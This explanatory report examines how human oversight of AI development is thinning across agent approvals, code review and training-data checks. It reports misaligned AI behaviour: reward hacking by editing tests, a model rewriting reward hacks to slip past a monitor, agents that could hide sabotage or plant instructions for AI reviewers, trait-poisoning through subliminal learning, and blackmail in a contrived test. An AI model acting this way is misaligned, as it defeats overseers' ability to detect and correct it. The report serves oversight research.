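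Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't seem to solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either case-by-case approval or automated review. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

For most users, then, the classifier is probably the safer check. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. A classifier's mistakes may also be more alike than people's, since every session that uses the same model shares its weaknesses. OpenAI warns that its reviewer gives no assurance against a model that strategically hides its intentions and might act inside the sandbox or make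 a harmful request look innocent.

### What people learn from the actions they see

A person who approves actions one by one also learns how the agent works. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can observe, such as changes, logs and the agent's written reasoning. One said of seeing only the final result, "I find it hard to understand what it did".

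Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made roughly 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. An engineer who never sees those actions may not learn that the agent habitually deletes checkpoints when space runs short, since every deletion so far may have been harmless.

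People who click "approve" without reading don't learn anything either, so the loss falls mainly on those who were paying attention. They could recover some of what they lose by reading records. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67 percent said they checked the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. But only 20 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing what their agents did, and a record made after a deletion can't prevent it.

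People engage more with an agent's plans. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the approach rather than any danger, but they show that someone has read the plan. A plan to "free disk space" might still leave out which files the agent will delete.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, according to Anthropic's current documentation. This may reduce human oversight. In its February study, Anthropic described the agent's pauses to ask questions as an important form of oversight, and found them more common than human interruptions on complex tasks. By default, according to the same documentation, the classifier blocks some actions, including merging a pull request that no human has approved. An agent can therefore run hundreds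 of commands without a person seeing them and still need a person's approval to merge the resulting code.

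## Reading code before it is merged

That approval normally comes at the end of a code review. The reviewer reads a diff, which marks the lines a change adds and removes, and can open the rest of the repository to see what depends on them. The reviewer comments on particular lines, and the author replies or revises the code until the reviewer is satisfied. Automated tests usually run as well, but they cover only the cases someone thought to test.

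*The End of Code Review*, by Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, traces code review to formal inspections at IBM in the 1970s. It draws on studies at Microsoft and Google that identified four purposes: finding defects, enforcing conventions, passing on knowledge, and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. Finding defects includes looking for security holes. For example, a reviewer may notice that a new program writes passwords to a log, even though it passes every test.

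Reviewers find fewer serious defects than one might expect. In a study at Microsoft, most comments concerned style, small improvements and the author's intent, and a later paper concluded that code reviews there "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. Other researchers found fewer defects after release where reviews had covered more of the code, but disciplined teams may both review more code and write fewer defects. Reviews may more dependably help engineers understand each other's code. An engineer who had read the sixty-line change to the log-copying program would know where to look months later, when someone noticed that the longest logs were missing.

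### The amount of code to read

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects similar figures from other leading companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that AI writes 80 percent of its code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in a 2026 keynote that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code and that engineers approve it.

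Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told a conference in June that Claude had written all of the product's code and that he hadn't written a line by hand in about eight months (Fortune, 2026). In January he said he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, according to an earlier report by Fortune (2026). A colleague who spent ten minutes reading each of the 27 would need four and a half hours.

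People could still read every line of this code, but the volume makes that hard. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But more code still means more to review, even if some of it is padding.

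Monperrus cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review. If that was true at Anthropic in 2024, reading eight times as much code at the same pace would take 80 to 120 percent of developers' hours. Engineers who no longer type code have more time to read it, but probably not eight times as much.

Individual contributors can now produce several days' work in one day. Epoch AI studied 7,524 pull requests merged into the public repository of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes were estimated at more than 24 hours of work, which leaves somebody else with more than three ordinary working days' output to check.

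### Anthropic's automated reviewer

Anthropic has responded by having Claude also check each change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it can merge. In a retrospective test, the company found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users.

Every bug in that test had already got past Anthropic's human checks, so human reviewers would score zero on the same sample. The result shows that AI review can add to human review, but not that it can replace it. Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 bugs, and people catch 70 and the AI reviewer catches 10 of the remaining 30, for a total of 80. The AI reviewer alone might catch anywhere from 10 to 80, depending on how many of the other 70 it would also find, and Anthropic's test left those out. Anthropic also gives no rate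 of false alarms, which matters because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all the bugs.

Customers who follow Anthropic's advice would still have a person approve every pull request, but people would read much less of the code. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, Anthropic's guide to the software development lifecycle, recommends layers of review by agents, with human review reserved for regulated and critical code. It argues that line-by-line reading can't keep up once agents write most of the changes. A code owner, the person responsible for that part of the repository, still approves each pull request, and the automated findings can't approve or block one on their own. The owner is meant to judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

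### Staff who have stopped reading

In July 2026 Cherny posted a guide, "Steps of AI Adoption", on X. Bodkin and colleagues quote his remark that "Anthropic is on step 3 and pushing toward 4." At step 3, the safeguards are automatic reviews and control over what goes into the agents, and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run while people set the direction and look at exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check that staff understand what the agents have built.

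Two OpenAI researchers have described a similar change. Daniel Selsam wrote in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and that colleagues throughout the company were quickly becoming more dependent on models. A researcher who posts on X as roon wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to read another's output. He said that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code."

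These are three people's impressions, and each had a reason to emphasise the change. Cherny runs the product that makes it possible, and Selsam was writing a warning. Their agreement is still informative because their motives differ. A count of merged changes that a person had read would be much better evidence, but no leading lab has published one. Bodkin and colleagues found no published measure of how well staff understand the code that agents write.

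Cherny's account can also be true even if every formal approval is still required. If people step in only when something is flagged, many of those approvals probably come from someone who has read a summary and seen that the automated review found no problems.

### Review in open-source AI projects

Anyone can inspect public repositories, so Bodkin and colleagues counted human reviews there. Their study covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. It compares the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

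They detected AI use from the traces that coding tools leave. Some tools add a signature to commits, the saved steps that make up a change. Some agents submit pull requests from their own accounts, and others give a recognisable name to the branch, the separate copy of the code where they prepare the change. About 17 percent of pull requests had these traces by the second quarter of 2026.

The true share is certainly higher. OpenAI's Codex leaves no such trace by default when run from the command line, and many projects combine a change's commits into one when merging, which erases the signatures. Overcounting is small. Fewer than half of the branch names that pointed to Cursor or Claude had other supporting evidence, but requiring it would lower the total only from 16.83 to 16.72 percent. The group without detected AI use must therefore include a good deal of AI-written code.

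Bodkin and colleagues separated out 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. They chose these accounts by volume alone, so some may use ordinary scripts and little AI. The table gives monthly figures for early 2024 and for June 2026.

| | January to March 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that a person reviewed, no AI detected | 77–78% | 79% |
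| Merged changes that a person reviewed, AI detected | none detected | 71% |
| Merged changes that a person reviewed, high-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% |
| Human comments per thousand lines, no AI detected | 3.9–4.1 | 1.8 |
| Human comments per thousand lines, AI detected | none detected | 1.4 |
| Human comments per thousand lines, high-volume accounts | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

Ordinary contributors still usually have a second person review their changes. The lower review rate for changes with detected AI seems to come from a few busy repositories where people review a smaller share of all changes. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of core contributors, the June review rates were 78.1 percent for changes with detected AI and 78.2 percent for those without.

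The high-volume accounts have changed more. Since February 2026, people have reviewed fewer than 30 percent of these accounts' merged changes. Much of the fall comes from repositories new to the sample, since the June rate was 44 percent in the 332 repositories active throughout. The accounts' share of all merged changes also grew, from 4.7 to 15.2 percent. For the three groups combined, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from about 76 percent in early 2024 to 69 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

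Comments fell much further than reviews. By June, human comments per thousand lines were down to 36 percent of the early 2024 rate for changes with detected AI and 46 percent for the rest. The simplest explanation is that people kept commenting as before while the amount of code grew. The median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024, or 2.83 times as much. If the number of comments stayed the same, the rate per line would fall to

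1 / 2.83 ≈ 0.35

or about 35 percent of its old level, very close to what Bodkin and colleagues found for AI changes.

The match is only suggestive, because the two numbers describe different groups. The 183 percent is a median for 337 regular contributors and counts everything they submitted. The comment rates combine merged and reviewed changes from tens of thousands of authors. The number of comments also rose. Excluding the high-volume accounts, the monthly figures imply an increase from about 18,000 comments a month in early 2024 to 37,000 in June 2026, while the code in reviewed changes grew from 4.5 million lines a month to 21 million. Some of both increases comes from repositories that joined the sample.

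By the same figures, the average number of human comments per reviewed change fell from about 1.45 to 1.1, whether or not the change showed signs of AI. The average length of a change grew from about 370 lines to 600 where no AI was detected and 770 where it was. Larger changes therefore account for most of the fall in comments per line, and fewer comments on each change account for the rest.

Fewer comments don't always mean less attention. An AI reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious faults, or the code may have improved. A person may also read 700 lines carefully and find nothing to say. The study counts generated files as code, although nobody would comment on them line by line, and it leaves out comments in a review's general summary. Still, the code would have to have improved a lot to explain the whole drop, and reviewers also commented less on changes with no sign of AI.

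### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when more code arrives than reviewers can handle. It follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year, with AI's help.

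At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI and can't say how much of the rest AI caused. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Over the period, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

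Human reviews also became thinner. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Approvals without any comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, which meant many more of them as the total grew. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were later about 310:

| Per 100 pull requests originally | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
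| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 150 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew ninefold at this company, even though people were commenting on more pull requests than before. Reviewer activity alone would not have shown this increase.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against the fear that less human review would quickly fill the product with broken code. AI was writing about 90 percent of the company's pull requests by the end of the study.

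Reverts are weaker evidence about the faults that matter most for safety. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Reverts also miss security holes that nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain. A change that stopped long logs from reaching a monitoring system would probably never be reverted, since no user would complain and the monitoring system would show fewer problems.

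The same study suggests that human review can disappear without a decision to abolish it. The company set a target for merged pull requests but none for how much of the code people read. Late in the period, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Its main measure of success recorded the additional output but not who had checked it.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

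The value of the exchange depends on what the AI reviewers catch, and measuring that requires changes with known faults. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, took 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 public repositories. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the change merged, and people had found the other half later. Each AI reviewer received the original pull request, without its later history or any hint that it contained a bug. It passed if the bug appeared among its five most serious findings.

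The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 percent of the bugs, up over five months from the 47.7 percent found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each pull request took Opus 5 about ten minutes and cost about $3.

| | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 5 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs that people caught before merging | 100% | 79.6% | 100% |
| Bugs that people found only later | 0% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
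| All bugs | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |

This comparison includes bugs that human reviewers caught, which Anthropic's retrospective test left out. Claude missed about a fifth of them. Dropping the human reviewers would lower the share of bugs caught from 82.1 to 71.9 percent, while dropping Claude would lower it to 50 percent. The researchers fixed the human score at 50 percent by choosing equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed, although they had found the two to be about equally common when they collected the sample. On these figures, a team that could have only one kind of reviewer should choose the AI, but keeping people as well would catch a useful number of additional bugs.

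AI reviewers may perform worse at a frontier lab than they did on public code, because most of the lab's code is private. On 800 further bugs from two very large private repositories at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5 percent. Only 23 percent of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 percent in the public sample. Finding the others required knowledge of the wider project. The reviewers were also less likely to detect bugs in larger changes, and agents tend to produce larger changes.

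Human reviewers were better than AI reviewers at spotting problems that would make code hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs. *Code Review Agent Benchmark (2026)* likewise found that AI reviews often concern different aspects of the code from human ones. Yang and colleagues also saw AI reviewers accept misleading descriptions of a change, which would help an agent pass off a harmful change as routine. Anthropic's auto mode classifier avoids a similar problem by not reading the agent's explanations, but a code reviewer needs the description to know what the change is supposed to do.

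Other benchmarks give much lower scores, largely because they test weaker systems. In March, Kumar (2026) found in *SWE-PRBench* that eight models detected 15 to 31 percent of the issues human reviewers had raised. In November, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) reported in *CR-Bench-v2* that the best of nine systems caught about a third of known defects. Their strongest models were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, well behind the current ones, and the simplest setup gave the model a single pass over the diff. These results show how much the choice of reviewer matters, but they are no longer an upper limit on what AI can do.

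Pereira and colleagues found that 78 percent of the comments made by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, were useful, but that it found only 8.1 percent of the known defects. A team using it would see a steady supply of sensible suggestions and might reasonably conclude that it was catching the bugs as well. Better models won't remove this problem on their own. The only way for a team to learn how many bugs a reviewer misses is to test it on changes with known faults.

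All these benchmarks use ordinary mistakes that somebody eventually found, so they leave out any fault that both people and AI overlook. They also don't include an agent that hides sabotage from its reviewer, so a score of 72 percent is weak evidence of how often a reviewer would catch sabotage.

### Passing tests and being fit to merge

A team that dropped review and relied on automatic tests might merge many changes that a reviewer would reject. In March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a public project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. According to The Decoder's report on the study, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. They could object that a change didn't work, broke other code, or was poorly written.

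Maintainers are also inconsistent. METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent. Some of their objections to AI-written changes would therefore have applied to human-written ones too, and METR adjusted its scores to allow for this. The study still shows that reviewers can find many problems that tests miss.

Hyrax's blog post *FrontierCode* (2026) reports results from a harder benchmark that appeared in June. The software company Cognition worked with more than 20 maintainers to set the benchmark's standards for whether a change was ready to merge. On the most difficult tasks, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, met those standards 13.4 percent of the time. Because those tasks were chosen for their difficulty, the score doesn't measure how many everyday AI changes deserve rejection. Many of Anthropic's staff, however,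 believe that Claude's code in their own repository is now about as good as human code.

### The argument for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus accepts that human review of AI-written code is failing and concludes that companies should stop requiring it. He argues that AI can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people can, including finding defects, enforcing conventions, scanning for security holes, and explaining the code to anyone who asks. He also argues that requiring people to review AI-written code is a dead end, because they approve code that looks right and passes its tests, which gives only an appearance of assurance, and the queue grows as agents get faster. Finally, he claims that the few defects only a person would catch no longer justify the hours and delays.

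In his alternative, a second, independent agent reviews each change. People see a summary and step in when the agents are uncertain or the change is risky. He would no longer require human approval for every change, but would keep it for new architecture, high-risk changes, and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result.

The second part of the argument has the most support. The software company that He and colleagues studied ended up with many approvals without comment, and the open-source figures are consistent with this. If a reviewer approves forty changes without reading them, removing the approval step takes away little immediate protection. But it also makes it harder to go back to really reading changes, and engineers keep their skill at reading code partly by doing it.

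Monperrus had only indirect evidence about defects. He relied partly on benchmarks of how well agents write code, and he listed a controlled comparison of human and AI reviewers as future work. Yang and colleagues have since done something close to that comparison. Their results support his view that AI now finds more bugs than human reviewers do, but contradict his claim that people add too little to matter, at least where a missed bug could do serious harm. A person who catches one bug in ten that the AI would miss may well be worth the delay on code that monitors an AI lab's agents, even though they may not be on a shopping site.

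Monperrus considers the objection that an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, particularly if both come from the same family of models. He suggests using several different reviewers and requiring them to agree. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, however, using several agents improved detection by only 4.7 percent at more than five times the cost, and prompting one agent to explore further did slightly better. Monperrus also considers the risk that someone could hide instructions in a change telling the AI reviewer to approve it. He grants that nobody has fully solved this problem and that human reviewers don't have it.

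One objection is that reviewers protect a system's overall design and consider its ethical effects. He replies that these judgements belong in design documents and product decisions, since reviewers rarely make them when reading a diff. That is reasonable if a company does make them elsewhere. His reply is less convincing for engineers' shared understanding of the code, because although an agent can explain any file on request, an engineer has to suspect a problem before asking.

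Other researchers would keep a person as the final reviewer. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI (2026)* proposes that an agent remove simple errors and policy violations before a thorough human review. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone shows it is adequate, and they propose comprehension audits, in which staff explain their work to outside examiners. They disagree with Monperrus partly about who should bear the burden of proof. He asks what human review still adds to ordinary software, while Bodkin and colleagues ask what could go wrong if nobody at a frontier lab understands how its next model was built.

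Both sides would concentrate scarce human attention on the riskiest changes, which requires identifying those changes before a person has read them. An AI reviewer that judged the change to the log-copying program by its description would classify it as routine storage work. Anthropic's guide for customers suggests one way around this, which is to require human approval for any edit to certain protected files. A rule covering the log-copying program would send the change to a person even if every agent involved had called it harmless.

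## Choosing, labelling and grading training data

A rule that protects certain files works because every code change goes through a merge, which a person can block. Training data usually has no comparable step. It comes in millions of pieces, and people have examined it mostly while choosing text, writing examples, comparing answers or grading behaviour.

People who choose text for pre-training pick the sources and filters, then read samples of what remains. They might notice that a filter has removed every page about medicine, or that a batch contains private records or text planted to corrupt the model. A chemist writing an example answer about solvents might see that the instructions invite a dangerous reply. People who compare two answers can catch a confident falsehood or empty flattery. People who grade an agent's behaviour can catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score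 without doing the task, such as by editing a test instead of fixing the program. Few of these workers can halt a training run, so their checks depend on someone with more authority hearing about the problem.

### From human rankings to written principles

Paid labellers shaped much of the behaviour of early chatbots. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected people's rankings of a model's answers and used them to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used its predictions as the rewards in reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was also more truthful and produced less toxic text.

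Even with this method, people judged only some of the answers. The reward model scored the rest, so most of the training relied on predictions of what a labeller would have preferred.

Nine months later, *Constitutional AI* (2022) described how to train a relatively harmless assistant without human labels of harmfulness. People wrote a short list of principles, and a model judged answers against them. The researchers wanted AI to help supervise other AI because human supervision is hard to scale. They also wanted principles that outsiders could read, an assistant that would explain its objections to harmful requests instead of dodging them, and a way to change the training objective without collecting new human labels each time.

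This method made human oversight simpler in one respect, because a page of principles is easier to examine than thousands of separate labels. But a human labeller who came across something nobody had foreseen could give it a low score and tell a colleague. An AI judge might also give it a low score, but people read few of its verdicts.

### Data that models write and grade

Models now do part of the choosing, labelling and grading that people used to do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) lists models' uses in writing training data, filtering pre-training text, labelling preferences and judging outputs. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which describes their training and testing, says they were trained on synthetic data as well as internet text and other datasets. People are still involved, though. That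 system card has a section on crowd workers, as does Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which concerns an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the checks in more detail. Before training, the company checked its reinforcement learning environments for reward hacks and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its rewards. This process found many faults, which Anthropic fixed, but it missed others, and the company hasn't measured how well it works. In a separate evaluation, Anthropic scored environments on whether they might encourage a model to seek power. People reviewed only the highest-scoring environments and found nothing concerning.

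Monitors then read the training episodes as they happened. Anthropic used the same tools to filter the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Anthropic tested a key part of the system on realistic reward hacks, and the monitor caught about 90 percent of them often enough for each to count as a severe issue. It missed cases where the model did only the part of a task that would be graded. It also did not reliably detect a case where the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it, though a human expert in the subject might have rejected it.

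Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite reward hacks to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, none fell below the monitor's threshold for a severe issue. When the model was allowed up to 50 edits and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 percent fell below it. Anthropic considers the longer test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

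In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* described manual monitoring as the only general strategy against reward hacking so far, but said it was unlikely to scale as models' outputs grew more complex. Automated monitors therefore examine a lot of training that people would never have read.

People mostly keep the job of specifying what they want. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers chose traits and values for Gemini 3 Flash and trained the model on synthetic documents meant to instil them. A person can check the list of traits in a few minutes, but not whether every document conveys them and nothing else.

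### Who still gets paid to judge

Companies still spend heavily on human contributors. Mercor, which recruits contractors to train AI, said in October 2025 that it managed more than 30,000 of them and paid them over $1.5 million a day, according to Business Insider. That averages about $50 per contractor per day, which suggests many worked short hours or not every day. Some contributors are highly qualified. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* points to an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine into professionals who now teach AI to do their old jobs.

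Mercor has also made deep cuts. Business Insider reported that it had ended a project for Meta on which contractors, among other tasks, ranked models' answers. Futurism, drawing partly on the Wall Street Journal, reported that Mercor suddenly dismissed thousands of data labellers and then hired them back for a similar project. Wilkins's *Short Changed* describes companies such as Mercor scrapping thousands of contracts and restarting the work at much lower pay. These cuts are better evidence of worsening conditions than of automation, because the companies would have had little reason to rehire people whom AI had replaced.

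Headcounts at one supplier can also change when customers switch suppliers. After Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a rival of Mercor, several clients left Scale, and Mercor took on some of their projects. The total amount of human labelling might not have changed.

None of these figures separates safety work from the rest. Mercor's contractors caption videos and critique news articles as well as comparing chatbot answers, and the figures count a day's pay the same for any of these tasks. The number of labellers could rise while the share of training data that people read falls. If a company had equal amounts of human labels and synthetic data, then doubled the labels and increased the synthetic data tenfold, human labels would fall from half of the total to a sixth. Contractors who come and go at short notice may also have little chance to learn what normal data looks like, or whom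 to tell when something seems wrong.

### Traits that a reader can't see

Reading every training example might still not reveal what a model will learn from them. In experiments on what they called subliminal learning, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model, based on GPT-4.1, to love owls. They then had it generate data made up only of numbers and trained a "student" model on the result. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the training data was computer code.

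A harmful trait spread in the same way. The researchers took numbers generated by a misaligned teacher, removed those with negative associations, and trained a student on the rest. The student still produced harmful answers. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes a version where the student learned from the teacher's filtered reasoning. Students of well-behaved teachers didn't show the problem, so the training format alone wasn't the cause.

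The likely explanation is geometric. A model's parameters can be treated as a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Giving the teacher a trait moves it a distance *ε* from the starting model in some direction *d*. Training the student on the teacher's numbers moves the student by a small step *s*. The derivation in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the student's squared distance from the teacher before and after that step:

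change in squared distance = |s|² − 2ε(s · d)

where *s · d* is how far the step goes in the teacher's direction. If the teacher is 1 unit away and the student takes a step of 0.1, only a tenth of which points towards the teacher, the change is 0.01 − 0.02, or −0.01. The student has moved closer to the teacher as a whole, including the part that favours owls, though it was learning only to continue lists of numbers.

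Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student models starting from nearly the same point, and Cloud and colleagues found it mainly when both were the same model. Cloud told VentureBeat that developers could avoid the effect by using teachers and students from different families or with different base models. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models.

Companies train new models on older ones' output. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. If a company pre-trains each generation from scratch, the old and new models may differ too much for strong subliminal learning. Versions built on the same pre-trained model would be more exposed to it.

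Later researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to a training method called LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" limits how many directions it can change. They found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 percent when given none. The rate before training was 8.9 percent.

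Feng and colleagues corrected part of this finding in November. When they chose the best learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, separately for every rank, the peak in the middle disappeared and the lowest rank transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. Standard ways of restraining a model's changes other than LoRA also strengthened the effect, as did more training data. Full training needed orders of magnitude more examples than a rank-2 add-on to transfer the trait, but this offers less protection to companies with enormous datasets than to a small laboratory.

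Careful readers can sometimes find traces of a hidden preference in training data. In Feng and colleagues' phantom transfer experiment, a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions. Rules and an AI judge remove any answer that seems to reveal the preference, but students trained on the remaining answers still acquire it, even when they are different models from the teacher. Later researchers found faint signs of the preference in those answers, which people and AI judges could often identify. These signs may explain why the preference spread between different models, and they give human readers something to check for, which lists of numbers don't.

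A bias can also enter through the choice of examples. Suppose a dataset contains pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Someone gives a model a biased instruction and keeps the pairs for which the instruction most increases the model's leaning towards the preferred answer. Each pair gets a score:

score = log(odds with the instruction) − log(odds without it)

The odds are how many times more likely the model is to write the preferred answer than the rejected one. If the instruction raises them from 2 to 6, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A student model trained on the highest-scoring pairs can pick up the bias even though nobody has changed the text. A person checking any single pair would find nothing wrong, because the bias comes from which pairs were left out.

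Deleting suspicious examples may not help either. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an openly published model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it attempted blackmail in a contrived test. It largely did neither when trained on the answers that Olmo's developers had used. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date removed the confusion about dates, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

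The results are preliminary, and DeepMind doesn't think they are a case of subliminal learning, since the teacher and student started from different weights. But the practical problem is much the same for a person reviewing the data, who could remove every answer that looked wrong and still end up with a model that behaved as if those answers were there. Cloud and colleagues concluded that safety evaluations may need to trace where models and their data came from, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. Such checks would depend less on the people reading the examples and more on whoever keeps the records.

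### Errors that lasted for several models

A trivial fault at OpenAI shows how a grading error can spread. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. OpenAI investigated its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent. The company didn't find this alarming and traced the cause only months later, when the habit grew worse with GPT-5.4.

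Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5 percent of its responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions, about 78 times the rate per response for everyone else. OpenAI used its agent Codex to compare training outputs and found that a reward meant to encourage the personality tended to favour answers with creature words. The habit then spread to answers without the personality. Reusing a model's outputs as training examples can reinforce such a habit, and OpenAI found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause.

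People noticed the symptom by talking to the model, much as Hugging Face's staff had discovered that their system messages were missing. A labeller who saw one cheerful goblin in an answer would have had no reason to object. The pattern was visible only across many answers, which an agent could search faster than a person.

Errors that exposed models' reasoning to the grading system were harder to see and potentially more serious. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and monitors read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. If the system that assigns rewards can also read it, the model may learn to leave out anything that would lower its score. Anthropic disclosed in April that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to reward code in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude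 Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

The company had made a similar mistake before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, near the end of training. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, argues that someone who read 100 random samples of what the reward system received would probably have caught the larger error, if they knew the reasoning shouldn't be there. That error affected 8 percent of episodes, so 100 random samples would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of including at least one affected episode, compared with about 1 percent for an error affecting 0.01 percent.

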